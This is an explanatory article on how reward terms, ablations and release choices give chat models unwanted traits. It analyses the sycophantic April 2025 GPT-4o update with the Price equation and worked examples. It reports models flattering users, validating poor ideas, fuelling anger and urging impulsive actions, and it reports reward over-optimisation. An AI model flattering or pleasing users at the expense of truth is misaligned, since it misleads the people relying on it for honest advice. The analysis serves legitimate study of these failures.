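# Training signals and release decisions as causes of unwanted traits in AI models

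## How does a chat model come to have a trait, and who decides that it ships?

A chat model is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each run on a large neural network that learned to continue text. A trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as giving long answers, overusing a particular word, or readily agreeing with the user. Developers plan some traits and get others by accident. The most discussed accidental trait is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. Many people first heard of it in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

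An unwanted trait can reach the public in two ways. Training may have made answers with the trait more frequent because they scored well. Or the developer may have had several finished versions that happened to differ in the trait, and shipped one that had more of it. Both can happen in the same update, and a user who sees only the shipped model cannot tell which happened. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a company makes an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT as of May 2025, and the rest of the industry works in broadly the same way.

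### What training does to a model

Work starts from a base model. To make one, a developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at every point has it predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. What the network predicts depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. At first the predictions are useless. A procedure named gradient descent improves them: it works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the prediction error larger or smaller, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it does the same with the next batch of text, and so on for a very long time. As a formula:

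new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Nobody chooses the individual weights. People choose what counts as error, and the procedure finds weights that reduce it.

A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open models, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call everything that happens between the base model and the finished one post-training, and most of a chat model's manner comes from it.

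The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example answers, which at OpenAI come from people or from existing models, and runs gradient descent on them with the same next-token objective as before. The model becomes more likely to produce text like the examples, with whatever habits they share.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network writes several answers to a prompt instead of learning from a supplied one. A scoring system rates them, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Any trait that reliably raises the rating tends to become more common, whether or not the developer intended it.

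The source of the ratings therefore matters a good deal. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not tone, tact or helpfulness, so developers use a reward model for those. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model to predict those preferences by giving any answer a single score. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using objective checks where a task allows them and a learned reward model for the rest. Flattery is scored by the reward model, so its score is an estimate of what people like.

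Lambert stresses that a reward model's score is only a proxy for what users want. When training optimises too hard for that score, it keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, which researchers call over-optimisation. He counts sycophancy among its common signs in early chat models, alongside excessive apology and stock openings such as "Certainly!". He considers it an open question which kinds of error in the process produce which of these failures, so the use of a reward model does not by itself show that it caused them.

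Most developers calculate the reward by adding several scores, called reward terms. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses two terms: the output of a publicly available reward model, minus a penalty that grows with the length of the answer. OpenAI's list is longer and includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, and liked by users. The terms are also weighted differently, and the weights matter as much as the choice of terms. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer might score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights the totals are the same, so the flattering answer earns the higher reward if user approval is weighted more heavily than accuracy.

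| Weighting (accuracy / approval) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 | frankness |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | neither |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.75 | flattery |

A sensible developer might include each term in this example, and none of them rewards flattery directly. Changing their relative weights is enough to reverse what the model learns.

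The stages of training often repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. A trait can strengthen in one stage and weaken in the next. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for a 32-billion-weight open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat answers, the model scored 69.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 78.6 after training on preferred and rejected answers. The first final version, after reinforcement learning, scored 74.2, and a later version with more reinforcement learning scored 69.1 again. Over the same stages, its score on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 95.6 to 96.2. The changes in the chat score are several times the variation of one or two points that the team found when it repeated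 its noisier tests.

### What the release decision does

At the end of this process a developer usually has more than one finished model, each a candidate for release. Small differences in settings, or even in the random numbers that a run starts from, produce models that behave somewhat differently. For a new base model, Lambert advises trying ten learning rates (the step size in the formula above), narrowing the range, and then repeating the best few settings with different random starts. The aim is to make many runs and keep one that happened to turn out well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result as several variants of similar overall quality, each better at some tasks than at others, from which the developer has to pick an official one.

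OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before launch. It first runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to the model to catch what the tests miss, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, although in May 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. If the candidate still looks good, the company runs an A/B test in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Staff then compare the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the preferences in side-by-side comparisons and the patterns of use.

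People at the company then decide whether to release the model. According to OpenAI, no single number determines the decision, and staff may have to weigh good test results against a colleague's feeling that something is off. Outside users influence the decision through the A/B test, but they don't take part in making it.

Release selection, the choice of which candidate to ship, does not alter the models themselves. If a company has candidates A, B and C and ships B, all three keep the same weights, and the decision changes only which model the public talks to. Release selection can therefore give the public a model with a trait only to the extent that some candidate already has it. Training, however, can produce behaviour that no earlier version showed, through thousands of small steps in one direction.

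Choosing among *answers* affects a model's weights when developers then train on the chosen ones. In the second fine-tuning round of DeepSeek-R1, the developers had the model write many answers, kept the best and trained on them. When a company picks a finished model and serves it, no training follows, so the choice doesn't change the model's weights.

Developers also select, more slowly, the recipe for training a candidate: its data, reward terms, weightings and settings. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to its training separately and then combines them into one updated model. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model before settling on its final recipe, and he estimates that developing a recipe takes ten to a hundred times as much compute as the last few training runs. Recipe selection, like release selection, leaves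 the weights of existing models unchanged, but it determines what the next model will train on. If a team keeps a new reward term because test users liked the resulting model, those users' preferences become part of the next training signal.

A shipped model also affects its successor through training data. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training. It describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so a new version need not inherit the old one's weights, but existing models write some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more direct link. For each round of preference training, the team mainly used comparisons collected with the best-performing models from earlier rounds. A developer who picks a slightly more flattering model in one round may therefore collect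 slightly more flattering answers for people to compare in the next.

People who compare AI development to evolution disagree about which part of it corresponds to natural selection. In nature, whole organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and nothing computes in advance which genetic change would help. Gradient descent does compute the helpful change, for every weight at once, within a single model. Choosing between candidate models looks more like natural selection because it acts on whole variants and discards most of them, but traits then have to pass from one model to the next through training recipes and data. Whether gradient descent or the choice between candidates gave models such as GPT-4o their unwanted traits is a factual question, and the answer affects how well the comparison holds.

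### How one preference can enter twice

Training and release decisions are distinct routes to a trait, but they are hard to separate when the same preference influences both. Thumbs-up ratings are a clear example. OpenAI lists them among the A/B test measures that inform its decision to ship a model. In the April 2025 update, it also used them as a reward term in training, so they changed the model's weights.

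An A/B test before launch is a weaker safeguard when it measures something that training already rewarded. If flattery earns thumbs-up and training has rewarded thumbs-up, the model will have become more flattering, and test users will then reward it for the same thing. A good result shows that people liked the answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers were good for them.

Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena, does something similar for the whole industry. Its organisers went by the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or a failure by both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

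To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a model that leads by one unit has about a 73 per cent chance. The software picks the set of strengths that best fits all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The published score is this strength, rescaled. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, also includes an extension that LMArena uses for leaderboards that correct for answer style.

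The score measures what voters prefer in a short anonymous comparison, and developers can use that preference to train a model or to choose which one to release. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately once each has at least 1,000 votes. The results can then inform the choice of which variant to release, and Arena's *FAQ* tells voters that their feedback can influence "which models move forward". Under the same policy, Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models, and a company that trains on the data trains its model toward what voters prefer. A model may score well because it learned to appeal to voters or because it was the most appealing of many variants, and the score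 alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

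## What would show whether training or the release decision was responsible?

Saying that a training signal caused a model's flattery means that the same model would have flattered less if trained without that signal. Saying that the release decision caused it means that the developer would have released a less flattering model if it had judged the same candidates differently. A developer could test each claim by running the experiment it describes.

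### Two what-if tests

To test a training signal, a developer runs an ablation, which means retraining the candidate with only that signal changed and then measuring the trait. If the trait is flattery and the retrained model flatters less or not at all, the drop shows how much difference the signal made. A single retrained model is weak evidence because random starts alone make runs differ, so a careful team compares several runs with the signal and several without. The team also has to decide what replaces the signal. Deleting a thumbs-up term leaves the other reward terms in their old proportions, but giving its weight to the accuracy term changes those proportions, and the resulting models may flatter to different degrees.

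To test the release decision, the developer keeps the candidate models fixed and changes only the rule for choosing among them. A team that released the candidate with the best user ratings can ask which one it would have released if it had chosen by staff judgements of behaviour or by mathematics scores. This requires the candidates and their test results, but no new training. The size of the effect on flattery, for example, depends on the alternative rule. The effect is largest if the alternative is to pick the least flattering candidate and smaller on average if it is to pick at random. There may be no effect if the alternative is to pick the highest mathematics score, because the team might choose the same model. If all the candidates flatter users equally, changing the rule doesn't affect flattery.

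### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way to keep account of two such effects. George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation that compares two groups, usually parents and their offspring, and splits the change in the average of some characteristic into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The symbols have these meanings:

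- z is the parent's value for the characteristic, such as its height.
- Δz is the difference between the offspring's value, written z′, and the parent's.
- w is the parent's relative fitness, its share of the second group divided by its share of the first. Its average is always 1.
- Cov is the covariance, the average of the two quantities multiplied together minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other.

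In the Price equation, the covariance term measures selection, the change that comes from some parents contributing more than others. The remaining term measures transmission, the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that the equation follows from the definitions alone. It therefore makes no predictions, but it applies to any two groups whose members can be matched up, in biology or elsewhere.

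In a hypothetical case, a company's current model scores 20 on a test of sycophancy. The company trains five possible replacements, A to E, which score 22, 25, 30, 35 and 48, and releases E. To apply the equation, we can treat the candidates as the offspring of five identical copies of the current model, each making up a fifth of the starting group. Users receive only E, so its share has grown fivefold and its w is 5.

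| Candidate | Before training (z) | After training (z′) | Change (Δz) | Relative fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 48 | 28 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 32 | 12 | 1 |

The usual form of the equation is unhelpful here. Its covariance term depends on differences among the parents, and the five copies have none, so the covariance is zero and all 28 points of the rise count as transmission. Unlike biological parents, which differ before they reproduce, the copies come to differ only during training, and the choice is made after that.

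Another form of the equation suits that order of events. The philosophers Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, derive it by splitting the transmission term into Cov(w, Δz) and the plain average of Δz, then merging the two covariances:

change in average = Cov(w, z′) + average of Δz

The average of Δz is 12, so training raised the candidates by 12 points on average. The covariance is the average of w × z′ minus the product of the two averages, or 48 − 1 × 32 = 16, which is how many points the shipped model is above the average candidate. Training therefore accounts for 12 of the 28 points and selection for 16. If the company had shipped candidate A, training would still have contributed 12 points, but selection would have contributed −10, for a total rise of 2.

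The calculation needs scores for the candidates that never shipped. Biologists have the same problem with organisms that leave no offspring, because they can't observe how the offspring would have differed from their parents. Price set that difference to zero. In the example, doing so would attribute 5.6 points to training and 22.4 to selection. Assuming instead that the rejected candidates changed as much as the shipped one would attribute all 28 points to training. Okasha and Otsuka prefer to use the value that the organism would have transmitted if it had reproduced, which biologists can only estimate. But a company can test its rejected candidates if it has kept them. An outsider who has tested only the old model and the new one knows the total change of 28 points, but not how much of it came from training and how much from selection.

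The labels also depend on what counts as a member of the population. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation inside training. His population is a spread of possible settings for a model's weights, some of which perform better than others. He rewrites the covariance term as the amount of variation among the settings multiplied by the slope of performance against them. As the spread shrinks towards a single setting, that slope becomes the gradient which gradient descent follows. With two further terms, his general law for learning is:

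change in weights = M × f + b + noise

Here f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, and b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps. Gradient descent therefore comes from the covariance term in Frank's version, but belongs under transmission in the five-candidate example. The two versions are consistent because the units are weight settings in Frank's version and finished models in the example. Frank calls the law a notational partition of change, not an empirical hypothesis.

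### Why the split does not assign causes

The algebra that gives 12 and 16 does not establish that training was 43 per cent to blame and the release decision 57 per cent. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares the Price equation with a method economists use to split wage gaps into differences in education and differences in pay for the same education. Both splits hold whatever the causes are. They have a causal meaning only once someone specifies a what-if comparison and what stays fixed in it.

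Okasha and Otsuka make such comparisons by removing one factor at a time. If training had changed nothing, all five copies would still score 20, and so would the released model, so training made a difference of 28. If the company had given every candidate an equal share of users, the average score would have been 32, so selection made a difference of 16. These differences add up to 44, but the score rose by only 28. The extra 16 points are counted twice because they depend on both factors, since selection could raise the score only after training had made the copies differ.

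The same thing happens with a narrower question about one reward term. Suppose the company used a thumbs-up term only for candidate E, which would have scored 30 without it. Suppose also that users like flattery, so the company releases the most sycophantic candidate if it chooses by user approval and the least sycophantic if it chooses by behaviour. The table gives the released model's score.

| Rule for choosing | E trained with the thumbs-up term | E trained without it |
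|---|---|---|
| User approval | 48 | 35 |
| Behaviour | 22 | 22 |

The company used the term and chose by approval, so it shipped candidate E, which scored 48. Without the term, E's score would fall by 18 points, but the shipped score would fall by only 13, because the company would ship candidate D, which scores 35, instead. Keeping the term but changing the rule for choosing a candidate would lower the shipped score by 26. Making both changes would also lower it by 26, rather than by 39, the sum of the two separate effects.

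Starting from the score of 22 and adding the changes gives a different mismatch. Adding the thumbs-up term alone doesn't change the shipped score, and switching to the approval rule alone raises it by 13 points, but doing both raises it by 26. The term's effect therefore has no single general size, because it adds 13 points when the company chooses by approval and none when it chooses by behaviour.

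The Price split does not show this dependence. Without the thumbs-up term, the five candidates average 28.4 and the one scoring 35 is released, so the rise of 15 divides into 8.4 for training and 6.6 for selection. Removing this training signal lowers the training part by 3.6 and the selection part by 9.4, so the split had counted most of the signal's effect as selection.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) made the general argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. He separated two questions that people often confuse. It makes sense to ask which of two mutually exclusive causes produced a disorder, such as a single rare gene or many common ones. But when causes interact to produce a single result, he argued, it is impossible in principle to say how much each contributed. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting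 each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. But if one man lays bricks with mortar that the other has prepared, Lewontin thought it absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a trait into a genetic part, an environmental part and a remainder for their interaction. He called the method local because its results depend on which genotypes and environments are common in the population under study. The Price split is local in the same way. The company could always have kept its current model, so one might count it as a sixth candidate with a score of 20. The average then drops to 30 and the split becomes 10 for training and 18 for selection, even though the training and the release decision are the same.

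Lewontin wanted to replace such splits with what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The table of shipped scores above is a very small norm of reaction, with training recipes in place of genotypes and release rules in place of environments. The company can use it to see what each change would achieve, which it can't learn from the figures 12 and 16.

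Lewontin thought separate contributions make sense only when the effects are additive, meaning that each cause makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. Suppose the thumbs-up term had raised all five candidates by 5 points. Without it, the released model would score 43 under the approval rule and 17 under the behaviour rule. The term would then add 5 points under either rule, and using the approval rule instead of the behaviour rule would add 26 with or without the term. Together, these make up the 31 points between 17 and 48. Lewontin thought that people assume additivity far too readily, often because it is the simplest hypothesis. In the fruit-fly data he reproduced on larval survival at three temperatures, the lines for different genotypes cross, so which genotype survives best depends on the temperature.

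Causes can also interact within training. OpenAI found that each change it made for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. An ablation of any one change would have measured its effect with the others present, and these separate effects could easily have added up to more than the total effect of all the changes.

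### What the tests take for granted

The table of shipped scores assumes that a company can change its release rule without changing what it trains. Okasha and Otsuka make the equivalent assumption for organisms, that fitness does not influence the trait or how it passes to offspring, and they consider it perfectly realistic in biology. The assumption is less safe for a company, because staff who know that user approval will decide the launch have a reason to add a thumbs-up term, while staff who expect a review of behaviour have a reason to leave it out. A new release rule would therefore change the next set of candidates as well as the choice among them. The test still works for existing candidates, but it understates the effect of a lasting rule change.

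In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (2026) rejects Okasha and Otsuka's counterfactual account as ill-warranted and argues that partial derivatives of the terms of the Price equation describe the causes better. A partial derivative measures how an outcome responds to a very small change in one factor while the others stay fixed. This suits a reward term, because a developer can adjust its weight gradually. It suits the choice among five finished models less well, because small changes to the rule don't affect the shipped score until they change which model is chosen, and then the score jumps.

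The release decision can also affect a trait that wasn't the reason for the choice. Okasha and Otsuka borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, where the trait merely accompanies success, and selection *for* a trait, where the trait causes success. If candidate E had shipped because it was the best of the five at mathematics, the company would have selected a flattering model without selecting for flattery. The covariance would still be 16, and a behaviour-based rule would still have avoided the flattery. To find out which kind of selection happened, one would have to vary only the flattery and see whether the company's choice changed.

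A trait may also affect an outcome indirectly. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the example of an animal whose leg length affects its survival only through its running speed. A statistical analysis that includes both characteristics finds selection on speed and none on leg length, even though leg length affects survival. Similarly, a company might show that only user ratings influenced its choice of model, but flattery could still have determined the choice by raising those ratings.

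### What outsiders can look for

People outside a company can rarely retrain its models or rerun its release decisions, so they have to rely on what the company publishes, what its staff say and how the released models behave.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All the candidates have the trait to a similar degree | The choice among those candidates made little difference | Which data, reward term or setting produced the trait |
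| Only one candidate has it, and that one shipped | The choice brought the trait to the public | Whether its recipe or chance gave that candidate the trait |
| A reward term scores the trait highly | Training pushed towards the trait | Whether the push outweighed the other terms |
| Staff gave warnings before launch | The company had a reason to hold the model back | How the model came to have the trait |
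| Rejected candidates lack the trait | Another choice would have avoided it | Whether those candidates were good enough to ship |

Whether a trait appears in all candidates or only one is often a matter of degree. In the invented example, all five candidates are more sycophantic than the old model, and E is far more sycophantic than the rest. Someone might blame training if they knew only that all five had become worse, or the choice of E if they knew only that it stood out.

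Evidence about reward terms is easiest to get when a developer uses a publicly available reward model, because anyone can give it pairs of answers that differ only in flattery and see which scores higher. This shows whether the reward model rewards or penalizes flattery, but only an ablation can measure how much that affected the finished model. Even if the reward model doesn't reward flattery, training could still be responsible, since the flattery may have come from supervised fine-tuning.

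A warning before launch helps in judging whether the company acted carelessly, because it shows that the company had some reason to stop. It doesn't show where the trait came from, or that a replacement that flattered users less was available. A company can nearly always keep its existing model in service, so the decision to ship is a cause of everything a new model does, but only in a weak sense. A lack of warnings is weak evidence that the trait was absent, because testers may have been focused on something else.

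Rejected candidates are the best evidence about the release decision, and they are much more useful if the developer publishes the training recipes along with the scores. Suppose an outsider learns that candidates A to D flattered users much less than E, which the company released. The scores would fit equally well whether the company trained five random variations on one recipe and picked an extreme one, or added a reward for thumbs-up ratings to E alone. In the second case, the comparison is evidence for an effect of training as well as an effect of the choice. The rejected candidates must also be models the company could realistically have released, because a candidate that flatters nobody but fails at ordinary tasks was never a serious alternative.

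Developers rarely publish anything about the candidates they reject. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update covers the new reward term, the test results and some testers' doubts, but it doesn't describe any rejected candidates. For most other models, the public has benchmark scores for the released version.

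## Where did GPT-4o's flattery of April 2025 come from?

The public knows more about OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o than about most releases of a chat model. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the launch and a longer one on 2 May, writing both in a hurry and under heavy criticism. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller history in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The reporters had months to work, but their most important claims about the launch rest on unnamed sources.

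OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported.

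OpenAI says that the change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, even though it did not alter the model's weights. How much a given model flatters therefore depends partly on its instructions, which are separate from both its training and the decision to release it. No account suggests that the instructions caused the problem.

### What OpenAI changed in training

In a brief first explanation, OpenAI said it had adjusted GPT-4o's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second post, OpenAI said that besides adding the reward term for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it had worked on memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and on fresher data, among other things.

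OpenAI states these changes as facts but hedges its claims about their effects. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings likely made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. It doesn't explain how fresher data might have contributed, what the primary signal was, or how much weight any term had.

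This explanation combines two mechanisms. The new term may have rewarded flattery directly. It may also have reduced the primary signal's share of the total reward, leaving less to offset anything else in the reward that favoured flattery. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on an older measure of user preference, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The company then adds a term with a weight of 0.3. A neutral term gives both answers 0.6, while one that favours flattery gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.7.

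| New term | Where its weight comes from | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (primary 0.7, older preference 0.3) | – | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Neutral | Both older terms, in proportion | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | The primary signal alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Favours flattery | Both older terms, in proportion | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Adding a neutral term can tip training towards flattery if all its weight is taken from the primary signal. Thumbs ratings would then be harmless in themselves, and any other neutral term of the same size would have done the same damage. If the weight is taken from both older terms in proportion to their weights, the new term changes the result only if it favours flattery. OpenAI's wording allows for either mechanism or a mixture.

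Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company. On the Monday after the launch, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. After examining what went into the update, they decided that training had given too much weight to the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked. This may be the same finding that OpenAI published that Friday in more cautious words, rather than independent confirmation of it. The reporters don't describe how the teams reached it. Staff may have run an ablation by retraining the model without the ratings, or they may have looked over the list of changes and picked the most likely cause.

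OpenAI had also been training on its users' preferences since long before the April update. Most public information about this comes from *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025). ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". According to one person who worked on the model, the idea was to train a language model to share users' preferences, then put it into the algorithm and "max out the score". This describes a reward model, with ChatGPT's own users in place of professional raters.

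Side-by-side choices and thumbs ratings both record how someone felt about a reply soon after reading it. A side-by-side choice compares two answers to the same question, while a thumbs rating covers one answer and comes only from users who choose to give one. A user who takes bad advice because it came with praise may not discover that it was bad until weeks later, and neither signal would capture that. This limitation fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

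User approval apparently influenced OpenAI's choice of LUPO. Before GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who spoke to the *Journal*. But an anonymous version did far better on Chatbot Arena than OpenAI had expected. GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

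If these people are right, the April update added more training on user approval to a model that had already had a good deal of it. OpenAI calls the thumbs ratings an "additional" reward signal, which is compatible with this. However, OpenAI wrote in its first post that it generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, and in its second that the April update introduced them as a reward. Perhaps it used the ratings differently for earlier versions, such as to pick examples for fine-tuning. The sources don't show whether this is so, or whether LUPO was part of the primary signal that was supposed to restrain sycophancy.

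### How OpenAI chose HH

OpenAI's posts discuss the April model as a single candidate that passed or failed its checks, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a competition among many versions. Engineers made these new versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of its users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

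By then, how often users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking how often people used the product was controversial when the company began doing so in early 2023, because researchers saw no reason to care. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a product because it flatters them, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

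Before launch, HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off and was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder version. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some expert testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. This is hard to reconcile with the existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy before the launch. The company may have meant only that the word didn't appear in the formal test results, and a complaint about excessive praise could have been taken as a complaint about tone. OpenAI had a motive to play down a warning it had just ignored. The employees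 also had a motive to remember giving a clear warning, because they were speaking seven months later, when the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

The accounts agree that OpenAI weighed good test results and positive responses from users in A/B tests against the testers' doubts, and launched the update because users liked it. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call". Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its written guidelines for model behaviour, prohibited flattery. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

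### The version before HH flattered users too

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released in late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged this on the weekend of the complaints, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Company leaders had also received odd emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Some of those emails may have been about a version older than GG.

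Later reporting supports this. The Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-4o's retirement, *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (2026), describes the March version as still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than nine months after HH was gone. Silberling (2026) wrote in TechCrunch's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. She doesn't identify the test behind that ranking, so it is only weak support.

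According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI returned to a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. If so, users' experience after the rollback would be evidence about the November model, not about GG. But both newspapers report that OpenAI returned to the March version, and OpenAI's own phrase, the "previous" version, also fits the March release better.

The flattery of late April therefore had an older part, already present in GG, and a newer part that arrived with HH. If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward in the April update, those ratings can't explain the older part. LUPO could explain it, because it was in use much earlier. The way OpenAI picked GG over its rivals could also explain it, but nobody has publicly described that choice.

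OpenAI made a second release decision at the end of April, which has had much less attention than the first. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI stopped at GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Both models already existed, so the decision required no training. If the older version flattered less, as Altman's "last couple of" implies, then choosing GG kept a more flattering model in use by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI didn't choose GG for its flattery. In the terms that Okasha and Otsuka borrow from Sober, this was selection *of* a flattering model and selection *for* its ability in those three subjects.

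### What happens if one cause is removed?

OpenAI has published no ablation of the thumbs term. Its explanation implies that HH would flatter less without the term. But if the term's weight went back to the primary signal, retraining would both remove a reward for flattery and strengthen the signal that restrained it, so the experiment would not show which change caused any drop in flattery.

Memory and fresher data should be tested the same way, alone and in combination. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight possible recipes, and OpenAI may already have models for about five of them. It says each change had looked beneficial individually, which suggests it had tested a model with each change alone. GG roughly matches the recipe with none of the changes, and HH had all three. If OpenAI kept the single-change models, it could test them for sycophancy without any new training. If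 the model with only the thumbs term flattered about as much as HH, the ratings would be the most likely cause. If none of the single-change models flattered much more than GG, the cause would be the combination, as OpenAI's early assessment suggested. Other changes in the update, which OpenAI did not list, could still distort the comparison.

The effect of the release decision is easier to work out. If Model Behavior had been able to veto a launch, HH would have stayed inside the company, and users would have kept GG or received another finalist. GG was still available, since OpenAI went back to it within days. So whatever HH added to GG's flattery reached the public only because OpenAI decided to launch HH. This is one of the few firm causal claims that the evidence supports, though the same would be true of almost any bad update.

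Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. If they identified sycophancy, a rule that blocked only clear breaches of the Model Spec would have stopped HH. If they only felt that something was off, OpenAI would have needed a stronger rule that let vague unease outweigh good metrics, and many companies would hesitate to adopt one.

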